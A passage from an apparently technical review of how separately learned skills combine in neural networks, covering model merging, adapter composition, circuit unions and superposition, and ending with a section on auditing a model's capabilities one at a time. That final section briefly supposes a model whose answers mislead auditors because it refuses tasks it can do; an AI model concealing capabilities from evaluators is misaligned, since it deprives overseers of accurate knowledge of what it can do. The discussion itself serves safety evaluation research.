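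This model would also fail any composite task, but that failure would not be evidence about composition, because the model has already lost the separate skills to interference. By the researchers' criterion, about 75% of the merged weights mattered to only one of the four tasks. The researchers then applied a mask for each task, which keeps a merged weight change only if it agrees well enough with that task's own vector. This raised average success to 62.4%.

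Fu and colleagues redesigned a smaller model for merging, and it reached 90.2%, compared with 96.7% for separate models. But this system chooses one task's mask from the first camera images and keeps it for the whole attempt. Because it never uses two tasks' masks together, its scores measure only how well the merged model retains the individual tasks.

### Joining two facts

A model can also fail because it does not combine what it knows. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Position*, a paper that urges researchers to pause work on new ways of merging adapters. They used invented facts, which the models could not know from pretraining. One low-rank adapter learned who is married to whom (Narik's spouse is Frosk), and another learned where the spouses live (Frosk lives in Zint). The composite question asks where Narik's spouse lives.

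The researchers combined the adapters by averaging them or by routing, which weights each adapter by how well it matches the current input. The table gives the range of accuracy across six models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on composite questions that used real names with false facts.

| What the combined adapters learned | Averaged | Routed |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for each kind of fact | 2.9–7.8% | 1–8.8% |
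| The same two, plus a third trained on the composite questions | 10.8–56.9% | 73.5–100% |
| One adapter for each kind of fact, both also trained on worked two-step examples | 2–14.7% | 73.5–95.1% |

A single adapter trained on both kinds of fact scored at most 10.9%, so merging alone does not explain the failure in the first row. The second row does show interference. The adapter trained on composite questions scored 100% by itself, but averaging it with the other two cut this to 56.9% or less.

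The single-adapter comparison is not exact, because the paper describes step-by-step prompts for the combined adapters but not for the single one. It also reports accuracy only on two-step questions, so it does not show whether the models could still recall each fact after merging. But *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found a similar failure without merging. After fine-tuning on facts in separate documents, Llama 3 8B Instruct could not join them unless it wrote out its reasoning. It could sometimes join facts without written reasoning when both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

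The worked examples in the third row were about other people, and each stated the first fact, then the second, then the answer. When the researchers removed the steps and kept only the answers, routed accuracy stayed between 1% and 11.8%. Examples about different pairs of relations, such as where someone's spouse studies, still raised it to between 43.1% and 92.2%. The adapters therefore seem to have held the facts but lacked a procedure for joining them. But learning the procedure for other pairs did not always help. A library of ten adapters, five of them trained on two-step questions, scored at most 21.1% on a pair of relations that had not appeared together in its training.

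Chen, Hoang and colleagues also prove that adding two such adapters fails in a simplified one-layer transformer. Suppose the first adapter replaces Narik's old spouse with Frosk, and the second replaces Frosk's old home with Zint. On the composite question, the two adapters together change the output by approximately

*c*₁ · (Frosk − old spouse) + *c*₂ · (Zint − old home)

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ measure how closely the question resembles each one-step question. The output moves towards both Frosk and Zint, although only Zint is correct. A deeper network could in principle find Frosk in one layer and look up Frosk's home in a later one, so the proof does not settle what happens in real language models.

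### Chaining skills in written reasoning

Merged models did much better on procedures they had learned to write out step by step. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B separately on three such procedures. One picks a letter from each word and joins the letters, another finds the next letter of the alphabet, and the third multiplies a letter's ASCII code (the number that represents it in a computer). A composite prompt might ask for the second-to-last letters of "Tyjai Ahijah Denzil Amine", which are a, a, i and n, and then for the letter that follows n in the alphabet, which is o.

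A fourth composite task comes from Skill-Mix, a writing benchmark. Given a topic, the model has to write a short sentence that uses both a literary device and a rhetorical one. Another language model grades the sentence.

The researchers compared ordinary chains of thought with a new training format. In the new format, some training prompts end with random letters that stand in for an earlier piece of reasoning, and the model learns to write its own reasoning after them. At test time, they let the model write one piece of reasoning, then added a marker to prompt a second. In the table below, joint training covers only the two atomic tasks.

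| Method | Next letter, then multiply | Join letters, then next letter | Join letters, then multiply | Skill-Mix, full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model shown atomic examples | 2.0% | 0.0% | 21.3% | 31.8% |
| Merged, ordinary format | 70.4% | 54.8% | 77.0% | 29.8% |
| Merged, new format | 95.4% | 19.2% | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Joint training, ordinary format | 3.6% | 60.9% | 72.1% | 42.0% |
| Joint training, new format | 96.3% | 63.3% | 74.3% | 49.0% |
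| Trained on composite answers | not reported | 31.9% | 2.0% | 35.5% |

On the three letter tasks, merging with the ordinary format already produced most of the improvement over the base model. The new format barely changed the merged models' mean over the four tasks, which went from 58.0% to 57.4%, but it raised the jointly trained models' mean from 44.7% to 70.7%. For merged Qwen models, the new format beat the baselines on only two of the four tasks, although Yin and colleagues conclude that it does so across settings.

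The written reasoning helps explain some of these scores. On the first task, the jointly trained model in the ordinary format never used the next-letter procedure, while the merged model used both procedures in 85.3% of its answers. On the second task, merged models in the new format often stopped after the first piece of reasoning, and only 17.7% of their answers contained both procedures. In the ordinary format, 99.4% contained both but only 54.8% were right, so most of the errors must come from carrying out the procedures badly.

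The last row of the table is a weak baseline, because that model was trained on only 100 composite examples, none of which included reasoning. The paper also gives no composite scores for the separate source models. The researchers tuned the merging weights on a validation set for each task, so the merged models had a small advantage if those sets contained composite examples.

A simple way to forecast these results is to multiply the source models' accuracies, as with HuBERT's syllables. The next table compares this estimate with the measured scores in the ordinary format for Qwen and the older Llama 2-7B.

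| Composite task | Qwen: estimate | Qwen: measured | Llama 2: estimate | Llama 2: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter, then multiply | 89% | 70.4% | 86% | 2.0% |
| Join letters, then next letter | 70% | 54.8% | 83% | 12.5% |
| Join letters, then multiply | 77% | 77.0% | 71% | 2.3% |
| Skill-Mix | 55% | 29.8% | 34% | 11.0% |

The estimate is exactly right for one Qwen task, too high for the other Qwen tasks, and useless for Llama 2. The separate Llama 2 models were about as good at the letter procedures as the separate Qwen models, so an auditor who tested only those models would have missed the difference.

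Merging in a third skill that the task did not need changed the results again. Qwen's accuracy on "join letters, then multiply" fell from 77.0% to 44.3% with the ordinary format, and the other two letter tasks lost 14 to 16 points. The Skill-Mix score rose from 29.8% to 37.1%. A forecast would therefore have to account for every skill in the merged model, including those the task does not need.

### Solving maths problems with code

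In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a more practical combination in Llama-7B. They trained one adapter to solve maths word problems and another to write code. The composite test was GSM-Hard, which has 1,319 word problems with awkwardly large numbers. The model had to work out each solution and write it as a Python program, so that the computer could do the arithmetic.

Their method, called CAT, adds the two adapters' weight changes with separate coefficients for each layer *l*:

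Δ*W*ˡ = *α*₁ˡ Δ*W*₁ˡ + *α*₂ˡ Δ*W*₂ˡ

It learns these coefficients from a small sample of the maths and code training data, without seeing GSM-Hard.

| Model | Accuracy on GSM-Hard |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.91% |
| Code adapter | 8.04% |
| Maths adapter | 14.18% |
| Joint training on both datasets | 18.8% |
| Merged with CAT | 21.11% |

The merged model beat both source models and the jointly trained model. Part of its lead over the jointly trained model may come from following the required format more often, since the merged models wrote code more than 99% of the time and the jointly trained model sometimes didn't write any. TIES-merging did worse than joint training.

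Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merged model, which solves 21.11% of the problems, must be solving some that neither adapter could solve alone. The code adapter gains about 2 points over the base model and the maths adapter about 8, so together they should solve at most 16%. This limit holds only if each adapter still solves every problem that the base model could. Otherwise, the two adapters could solve up to 8.04% + 14.18% = 22.22% between them, which is more than the merged model solves. The scores are therefore good evidence that merging helps, but they don't prove that the merged model solved problems that neither adapter could. Comparing which problems each model solved would show whether it did.

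The same paper also tests reading comprehension combined with biomedical knowledge, and question answering combined with knowledge from a game manual. CAT did best on the first combination and beat most of the other merging methods on the second. In both cases, one skill mattered much more than the other, so a high score depended less on combining the two. In a further test with three prompt formats, joint training beat every merging method.

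CAT did much worse on two-step facts. Chen, Hoang and colleagues fitted its coefficients on half of the composite questions and got only 21% of the other half right, compared with 3% for simple averaging. They point out that GSM-Hard mainly changes the numbers in familiar problems. In their own test, they trained one adapter on ordinary word problems and another on problems with an extra clause, then tested the average of the two on problems with two extra clauses. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths scored 68% without the adapters and 34% with the averaged adapters.

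A smaller maths model fell from 47% to 24% in the same test. It wrote code for 12% of its answers before the adapters were added and for none afterwards, and the share of its answers with calculation errors rose from 29% to 56%. The adapters were trained only on solutions in ordinary language, so at least some of the loss probably comes from interference with a skill the model already had.

### New pairings of language and task

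A language and a task are more independent than two steps of a calculation, because one can summarise a text or answer questions in any language. *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2021) relies on this independence to combine an update for a language with an update for a task. Both updates are sparse, which limits conflicts between them.

In *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024) compared eight merging methods on pairings of this kind. They fine-tuned the multilingual model mT5 on five tasks, each in a different language, merged the resulting models, and tested the merged model on the same tasks in other languages. For images, they fine-tuned CLIP on 24 object categories, each in a single style, such as sketches of fruit. They tested the merged model on the 120 remaining pairs of category and style,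 such as photographs of fruit. The comparisons include the pretrained model, joint training and a separate model trained on each new pairing.

Tam and colleagues found that current merging methods often perform poorly on new pairings. For image classification, methods that did better on the source tasks also did better on new pairings. For language, the relationship was reversed, so a benchmark that measured only source-task performance would tend to favour methods that do worse on new pairings. Merging more models generally lowered performance on the source tasks and raised it on new pairings.

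### Combining outputs instead of weights

Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, ask when a combination is guaranteed to work. They leave the models' weights alone and combine the probabilities that the models give to each possible next token. With a base model *p_b* and two specialists *p*₁ and *p*₂, the combined probability of a token *y* is proportional to

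*p_b*(*y*) · [*p*₁(*y*) / *p_b*(*y*)] · [*p*₂(*y*) / *p_b*(*y*)]

In logarithms, this adds each specialist's difference from the base model, just as task arithmetic adds differences in weights.

Suppose the base model copies a string, the first specialist copies it but changes every A to B, and the second copies it but changes every C to D. At an A, the second specialist matches the base model, so its ratio is 1 and the first specialist determines the output. At a C, the first specialist matches the base model and the second determines the output. The combined model therefore makes both changes, and it did so perfectly in the researchers' experiment.

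The guarantee holds only if at most one specialist differs from the base model at any step. If two differ at once, the rule can exaggerate any preference they share. For example, if the base model gives a token a probability of 50% and both specialists give it 80%, the combined probability is 94%.

The simplest version of the theorem also requires the specialists' parts of the answer to be independent. A second version allows the text written so far to determine which specialist acts next. This version could cover a proof that applies one trigonometric identity and later another, provided only one specialist is active at each step.

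This condition has to hold on the composite prompts, so testing the specialists only on their own tasks cannot establish it. Even when it holds, the combined model only follows the right specialist at each step, and that specialist may still make mistakes when it continues from text that another specialist generated.

Kumar and colleagues prove that adding weights has the same effect as adding outputs if the models are linear and each specialist changes different outputs. For real networks, they offer only an analogy with weight disentanglement, which assigns each input to a single task. The analogy is useful because a language model's input at each step includes everything it has written so far. A disentangled merged model could therefore use one task vector while joining letters and another while finding the next letter. This would work only if the model wrote down the joined letters first,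 so it would not help with a chain the model has to complete internally.

The larger experiment combined maths and coding versions of Gemma 2 2B but tested the two skills separately. The combined model scored 41.2% on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, compared with 50.2% for the maths specialist. On the coding benchmark HumanEval+, it scored 30.5%, compared with 24.4% for the coding specialist. These results show good retention and some transfer between skills, but not whether the model can use both skills together. Combining more than two specialists sharply reduced the quality of the model's text.

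### Do independent skills combine more predictably?

Skills that vary independently may combine more predictably than skills where one needs the other's output, and some of the evidence fits this. Models rarely combined separately learned facts into a two-step answer, while multiplying accuracies worked well for HuBERT's syllables, although a fixed template put the syllables together.

The experiments by Yin and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison because they test both kinds of combination in the same model, but their merged Qwen models did worse when the skills were independent. The models scored 54.8% to 77.0% on chains of letter operations and only 29.8% on Skill-Mix, where neither device needs the other as input. Skill-Mix also had the largest gap between the measured score and the product of the source accuracies. The comparison is imperfect, since both devices have to fit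 into one short sentence and may interfere with each other. Language and task are more clearly independent, but there too, retention was a misleading guide to performance on new pairings.

The chains differ more clearly in whether the model had learned to write out the intermediate result. The letter procedures came with written steps, and two-step facts became much easier once both adapters had trained on examples with written steps. Prompting for steps was not enough for the facts, and training on written steps was not enough for every model. Qwen scored 77.0% on the letter procedures, while Llama 2 scored 2.3% on the same procedures.

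## Why the same operations succeed in some cases and fail in others

The table below compares the cases so far. "None" under composite task means that the study tested the combined pieces only on single skills.

| Case | Operation | Composite task | Measure | Controls | Claim met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out rules | Subtracting a subnetwork | Conjunction | Accuracy on each half of the rule | Networks with random weights | None tested |
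| String editing | Union | None | Whole answers correct | Source circuits | Extension for a few pairs |
| Proof steps | Matched union | Chain | Share of predictions kept | Mismatched union, random nodes | Extension likely |
| Two-step arithmetic | Union | Chain | Edges shared with the composite circuit | Other pairs of circuits | None tested |
| Grammatical agreement | Union | None | Accuracy on source tasks | Source circuits | Retention, mostly |
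| Image classes | Union | Choice | Accuracy on two classes | Random edges | Extension likely |
| Phonemes | Selective union | Choice | Accuracy on vowels and syllables | Separate circuits | Retention, by design |
| Task vectors | Addition, subtraction, analogy | Mostly none | Accuracy on source and control tasks | Joint training, random vectors | Retention in part, extension in some analogies |
| Merged language models | Weighted addition | Mostly chains | Whole answers correct | Source models, joint training | Extension in some cases |

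Extension is only "likely" for proof steps and image classes because one source circuit might have done the new task alone. No study made a forecast and then tested it.

The same operation can have opposite effects even within one study. In the string-editing model, one union gained the ability to echo, and another lost the ability to repeat. Networks small enough to check by hand show several ways this can happen.

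### A missing combiner

Consider a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1. One unit copies *a* to an output, and another copies *b* to a second output. A third unit takes both copies as input and sends ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) to a third output. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged, so the third output is *a* AND *b*, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

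The circuit for reporting *a* needs only the unit that copies *a*, and the circuit for reporting *b* needs only the unit that copies *b*. Neither circuit contains the third unit, so their union sets it to 0.

| *a* | *b* | Full model's answer to *a* AND *b* | Union's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The union gets three of the four inputs right (75%), although it cannot do the task at all. A circuit with no units would get the same score, and both would get 50% on a test with equal numbers of true and false cases. Mean ablation doesn't help, because it holds the third unit at its average of 0.25 for every input.

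The third unit is a bridge node, and the atomic circuits contain no information about it. Suppose a second network is identical except that its third unit computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 2), which is always 0. This network gets *a* AND *b* wrong when both inputs are 1. Its atomic circuits and their union are the same as the first network's, so no calculation that uses only the atomic circuits can predict which network can do the composite task.

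Whether a union lacks the combiner also depends on the data for the atomic tasks. Suppose every prompt for reporting *a* had *b* = 1. Then *a* AND *b* would always equal *a*, so a network could use the AND unit to report *a*. If it did, the circuit for that atomic task would contain the combiner, and the union could do the composite task.

The matched unions for proof steps may have done so well for a similar reason, since the atomic circuits may already contain much of what a nested proof needs. Sheng and Fu traced one AND-OR example in which an attention head writes information into the residual stream, and later feed-forward components use it to raise the scores of both `Or.inl` and `And.intro`. Atomic proofs also use these two commands, so the atomic circuits could easily include some of this route.

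### Redundant units

Now suppose two units, *u* and *v*, both copy *a*, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A search for the smallest faithful circuit needs to keep only one of them. If one run keeps *u* and another keeps *v*, the intersection of the two circuits is empty, although both do the same task in the same network. Their union also does the task. Subtracting the circuit that contains *u* from the full model leaves *v*, so the model can still do the task.

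Chen and colleagues describe such structures as logic gates. In an AND gate, a component needs all of its inputs, while in an OR gate any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately, so removing one weakens the effect and removing two weakens it further.

The gates explain why the direction of activation patching matters. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, while denoising restores a clean activation in a corrupted run.

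| Gate with two inputs | Noising one input | Denoising one input | Which method finds both inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Breaks the gate | Has no effect | Noising |
| OR | Has no effect | Restores the gate | Denoising |
| ADDER | Weakens the effect | Restores part of the effect | Either |

Most circuit searches use noising, so they find AND and ADDER gates but miss part or all of an OR gate. Chen and colleagues derive that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. They also derive that the smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. A circuit extracted to reproduce a skill may therefore be the wrong one to subtract when trying to remove that skill.

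Their toy example combines all three gates. *B*₁ is *A*₁ AND *A*₂, *B*₂ is *A*₃ OR *A*₄, and the output adds *B*₁ and *B*₂. The network has six edges, and the smallest faithful circuit has five, because it can drop either edge into *B*₂. If two searches drop different edges, the circuits they find share four edges. The intersection of these circuits contains the whole AND gate but gives *B*₂ no input, so it loses half of the computation.

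Each OR gate with two input edges doubles the number of smallest faithful circuits, so ten such gates give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. If two searches each pick one of these circuits at random, they will choose different edges at five of the ten gates on average, and the intersection will have no input at those gates.

To recover the missing edges, Chen and colleagues run noising and denoising together. They classify edges by comparing the two resulting circuits, in effect using set operations on two circuits for the same task:

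- edges found only by noising belong to AND gates
- edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates
- edges found by both belong to ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on the name task, a year-comparison task and a grammatical-agreement task. For circuits with the same number of edges, removing the combined version damaged performance more than removing the noising version, while faithfulness was about the same. The combined circuits were also more repeatable. On the name task with 1,000 edges, Edge Pruning circuits from different random seeds differed at about 90 more positions when the search used noising alone than when it used the combined version. For EAP, the difference was only about five. Chen and colleagues attribute EAP's stability to its noising version finding no OR edges at all, so a method can be repeatable and still leave out the same part of the circuit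 every time.

The classification depends on the method as well as the network. It works only if the noising and denoising circuits have similar sizes, since otherwise ADDER edges end up in the wrong group. The share of each gate also varies with the search method. Stronger evidence for the gates comes from removing one or two edges into the same component, which had roughly the effects that the definitions predict. For example, removing a single OR edge changed little.

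In the name circuit, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions. This fits the small networks above, where duplicates do the same job and a combiner brings together two different jobs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence of duplication in a larger model, Llama-2 7B, where a study found several interchangeable pathways writing the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning.

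### Interference

A union can also fail because it contains too much. Suppose task A is a choice between a right and a wrong answer, and call the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score the margin. The model is right when the margin is positive. On task A, three units affect it:

- *p* raises the margin by 2
- *q*, which task B needs, lowers it by 3
- *r* raises it by 2 and so offsets part of the effect of *q*

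Task A needs only one unit, either *p* or *r*. Task B needs only *q*, which is the only unit active on that task and raises the score of the right answer. Suppose the search keeps {*p*} for task A and {*q*} for task B.

| Units that work normally | Margin on task A | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q* and *r* (full model) | 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 | Right |
| *p* (circuit for A) | 2 | Right |
| *p* and *q* (union) | 2 − 3 = −1 | Wrong |

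The union gets task A wrong, although its source circuit and the full model both get it right. The circuit for A works only because it leaves out *q*, while the full model contains both *q* and *r*. Similarly, in the string-editing model, the shift circuit and the full model were both accurate, but the union of shift and echo did much worse.

Wei and colleagues attribute the failure of their plain unions to density domination and to this kind of interference, in which a weight or edge that is crucial to one circuit can harm another.

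When every unit adds directly to the scores, as here, one can calculate the effect of a union in advance:

margin of *A* ∪ *B* on task A = margin of *A* + total contribution of the units in *B* ∖ *A*

The union fails when the added units lower the circuit's margin by more than its original size. Accuracy alone does not measure that size. A circuit with a margin of 0.1 on every prompt and one with a margin of 10 both score 100%, but the first is much easier to disrupt. In a deep network, this margin calculation is only approximate, because later units respond to changes in earlier ones.

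The number of added units also matters. If 100 units each shift the margin up or down by 0.1 at random, the typical total shift is 0.1 × √100 = 1. With 10,000 units, it is 10. Unions of small circuits, such as GPT-2's grammar circuits, should therefore work better than unions of large ones.

Redundancy can sometimes resolve interference. If the model has a duplicate of *q* that helps task B but doesn't affect task A, the union could contain the duplicate instead of *q* and keep both skills. Chen and colleagues suggest using their gates to look for such substitutions. If task A needs an edge that task B requires to be absent, and the edge belongs to an OR gate in task A, the union can drop it and rely on another edge into that gate. Deciding which tasks can be combined could then be treated as a logic problem of checking whether some choice of edges satisfies all of them. They leave this to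 future work.

An ordinary mask does not contain enough information to explain why unions and intersections work in some cases and fail in others. A zero in the mask can mean that a component harms the task, is irrelevant to it, or duplicates something already in the circuit. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to switch each missing component back on and measure how the circuit's margin changes.

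### Many circuits for one task

Duplicate units are a simple reason why a task can have more than one faithful circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a more extreme case in GPT-2. The researchers extracted one circuit of edges with DiscoGP, then repeated the search with an added penalty for reusing edges from the first. On the name task, this produced the following pair:

| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
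|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges in their union, an IoU of 4.1%. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, though the paper describes the overlap as close to chance. Pairs of circuits for eight other benchmarks had an IoU of 5% to 11%, and each circuit was at least 91% accurate.

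Removing circuit 1 removes only the 96 shared edges from circuit 2, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly below guessing. These circuits are therefore not independent duplicates, because a duplicate would still do the task after the other was removed. Either some of the shared edges are essential or the rest of the model interferes with circuit 2.

Good evidence suggests that a few shared edges matter a great deal. The researchers extracted 20 circuits for the name task, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20, but these 11 did the task with over 90% accuracy when everything else was turned off. The paper emphasises how little the circuits share, but this is also one of the best results for an intersection, because the tiny part left still works. All 20 circuits were for the same task, so the result doesn't show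 that an intersection would find a skill shared by two different tasks.

Three of the 11 edges were enough for an accuracy of 86.7%. They form a path from the input through the first feed-forward block to one attention head and then to the output. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to 31–32%. This is worse than guessing, so the model usually preferred the wrong name. Someone who tested these edges one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

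Whether the three edges are necessary depends on how one defines the task. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, they could not find a circuit for the whole name task with more than 80% accuracy. They then split the prompts by the order of the names, separating "After Anna and Tom left, Tom …" from "After Tom and Anna left, Tom …". Each half had a sparse, accurate circuit that used none of the three edges.

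The three-edge circuit may also do the task differently from the full model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified its attention head as a negative mover head, which lowers the score of any name it attends to. The three-edge circuit removes the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head should attend equally to every earlier position. Because the repeated name occurs twice, the head would suppress it more than the other name, and the right name would score higher. In the full model, the same head mainly attends to the right name and suppresses it. If this explanation is correct, a union that restored the missing inputs could turn the head's contribution from helpful to harmful.

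The circuits are not unique partly because DiscoGP used a lenient test, which only required them to rank the right name higher. Many sets of edges might do this for different reasons. With the same objective, the least similar pair of Edge Pruning circuits had an IoU of 0.06, compared with 0.34 when the search had to match the full model's probabilities for every word. Mondorf and colleagues also matched full distributions, with a search that adds no random noise, which may help explain why their five seeds produced identical masks.

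A stricter objective still leaves a lot of disagreement, with an IoU of 0.34. Arbitrary details of a search can also change its result. ACDC, an earlier method that tests edges one at a time, found different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it visited the attention heads within each layer. Its circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run.

The paper's theoretical explanation is that many different sets of edges can add up to nearly the same output. There are about 848 million ways to choose 10 edges out of 40. If each choice produced a total between −100 and 100, every interval of length 1 would contain more than four million of these totals on average. Small differences between totals do not change the model's answer as long as the right answer wins by a comfortable margin. The proof assumes that the edges' contributions add up approximately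 linearly. It shows that different faithful circuits exist, but not that each corresponds to a separate mechanism the model learned.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, and found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

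The 85 circuits may not all be different mechanisms. Adding a connection that does nothing usually leaves a perfect circuit perfect, and the two versions are counted separately. Still, small size alone did not identify a single explanation. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because a network with more to do should have less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Large language models are much wider and are trained on far more tasks, so these results do not predict how many circuits a typical skill has.

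Forecasting does not require a unique circuit. Méloux and colleagues point out that one can judge an explanation by whether it is useful for prediction or control. If every pairing of a faithful addition circuit with a faithful multiplication circuit gave the same forecast for two-step problems, a researcher could use any pair. Every union gives the same answer with the duplicates *u* and *v*, but with *q* and its harmless duplicate, the choice determines whether the union can still perform task A.

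### Circuits in superposition

The networks in the worked examples have only a few units, while a language model needs an enormous number of skills. One theory of how they fit is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity and letting the patterns overlap. *Circuits in Superposition*, a post from the AI safety group Apollo Research, extends this idea from storing features to running whole circuits. It argues that a network can contain many more small circuits than it could if each had its own neurons, provided that only a few are active on any one input.

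The construction spreads each neuron of a small circuit over several neurons of the large network and reads its value as their average. Suppose circuit A has a neuron spread over network neurons 1 to 5, and three other circuits each share one of these five with it. When A is inactive, its neuron should have a value of 0. If one of the other circuits sends a signal of 1 through its shared neuron, the value becomes 1/5 = 0.2, which the network can ignore if it treats values below 0.5 as noise. If all three send a signal at once, the value becomes 0.6 and A wrongly switches on.

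The original post underestimated how errors build up over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects the construction and explains where most of the noise comes from. Signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones, and the next layer carries some of this back into the active circuits as noise. The typical error in an active circuit at layer *l*, from the second layer on, is roughly

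√((*l* − 1) · *z* · *T* · *d*² / *D*²)

Here *T* is the total number of circuits, *z* the number active at once, *d* the number of neurons per layer in each circuit, and *D* the number per layer in the large network. For example, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could give 1,000 circuits of width 10 their own neurons. If it holds 10,000 such circuits instead, the formula gives these errors for a signal of size 1:

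| Circuits active at once | Error at layer 2 | Error at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

These numbers only illustrate the trend, because the formula leaves out constant factors. To keep even the worst errors small, the total number of circuits must stay below about *D*²/(*z*²*d*²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of active circuits therefore cuts this limit to a quarter.

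The construction shows what a network could do, but trained networks may work differently. It assumes that inactive circuits output exactly zero and tolerate a little noise, and that different circuits have unrelated weights. It also doesn't establish that real tasks activate few enough circuits. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework on a network whose weights were set by hand to perform many small rotations. A comment on the post says that the framework worked when *T*(*d*/*D*)² was below 0.004, which left little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. Superposition requires *Td* > *D*, so the network must be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit to meet this condition.

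If language models work roughly like this, the number of circuits that run at once should matter more than the number in a union. Joining two circuits for a prompt that needs both skills raises *z* only slightly, whereas a merged network that ran all 39 phoneme detectors on every recording would raise it much more. In a chain, every step counts towards *z* and passes its errors to the next. The original post says that its small networks could feed into one another this way, but the corrected version warns that its capacity result might not hold when circuits interact.

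Circuits that a task does not use also add noise, because the formula depends on *T* as well as *z*. Similarly, merging a third, unneeded skill into language models lowered their scores on chains of letter operations. The formula may not apply to these models, however, because separately trained adapters are not arranged to limit their overlap.

Extracting a circuit could also remove the parts of a network that keep noise under control. *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes a pair of neurons that together compute

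*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

This function equals *x* between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for anything larger, so it limits the effect of unexpected signals. If *x* never exceeds 1 on task A, the second neuron is always 0 there, and a search for a small circuit will drop it. If a union then adds components for task B that push *x* up to 3, the full model would still output 1, but the union would output 3. Testing either source circuit alone would not reveal this error, because it occurs only when signals from both are present.

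Mean ablation could add further noise, because neurons that should be silent in the construction keep sending a constant signal. Zero ablation silences them, but it did worse for most string operations, probably because later components rely on average activations.

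## Auditing a model one capability at a time

A safety auditor needs to know what a model can do, including what it can do by using several skills together. If circuits could be combined reliably, the auditor could extract one for each capability, assess each circuit, and infer the rest. This argument needs four premises:

1. The auditor's list includes every relevant capability.
2. The circuit for each capability contains everything the model uses for it.
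3. A circuit's performance shows how well the full model performs.
4. The circuits for the parts determine what the model can do with a combination.

The positive inference is that the model can probably do the composite task, because the auditor found the parts. The negative inference is that the model can't do it, either because no part is dangerous or because the union of the parts fails.

### The counting problem

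The argument is attractive because nobody could test every combination of capabilities. A list of 100 capabilities has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets in all.

Studying even the pairs by hand would take too long. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. At that rate, with 250 working days a year, one person would need about five months to interpret 100 circuits. All their pairs would take about 20 years, and all their triples almost 650 years.

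Automatic extraction is faster, but running unions on composite tasks, as Sheng and Fu did, still requires test prompts for those tasks, and anyone who has those prompts can give them to the full model instead. Circuits would save work only if they could predict the model's behaviour on a composite task without such prompts. They could also help when the model's answers are misleading, for example because it was trained to refuse requests that it could carry out.

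### Why a negative result is weaker

Each way that unions fail undermines a particular premise:

| Reason for failure | Premise it undermines | Mistake it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| The network divides tasks differently from the auditor | The list is complete | Nobody examines a capability that nobody named |
| The model has backups or alternative circuits | The circuits are complete | The auditor misses components that can do the same job |
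| The mask search finds an ability that the full model doesn't show | Circuit performance matches model performance | The auditor overrates the model |
| The model has a combiner outside the atomic circuits | The parts determine the whole | The union fails but the model succeeds |
| The model has no combiner | The parts determine the whole | The parts are present but the model fails |
| Components in the union interfere with each other | The parts determine the whole | The union fails but the model succeeds |

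Checking each capability separately can miss dangers that arise when a model combines them. For example, looking up someone's personal details and writing a persuasive message are both ordinary skills, but together they could produce a convincing scam.

Running the union of the circuits tests the combination with only one set of components. If the union succeeds, part of the model can do the composite task. If it fails, the model may still do the task with other components, because a circuit that suffices for an atomic task need not contain everything the model can use for it. To rule the ability out, the auditor would have to show that every other set fails too, and there are far too many to try.

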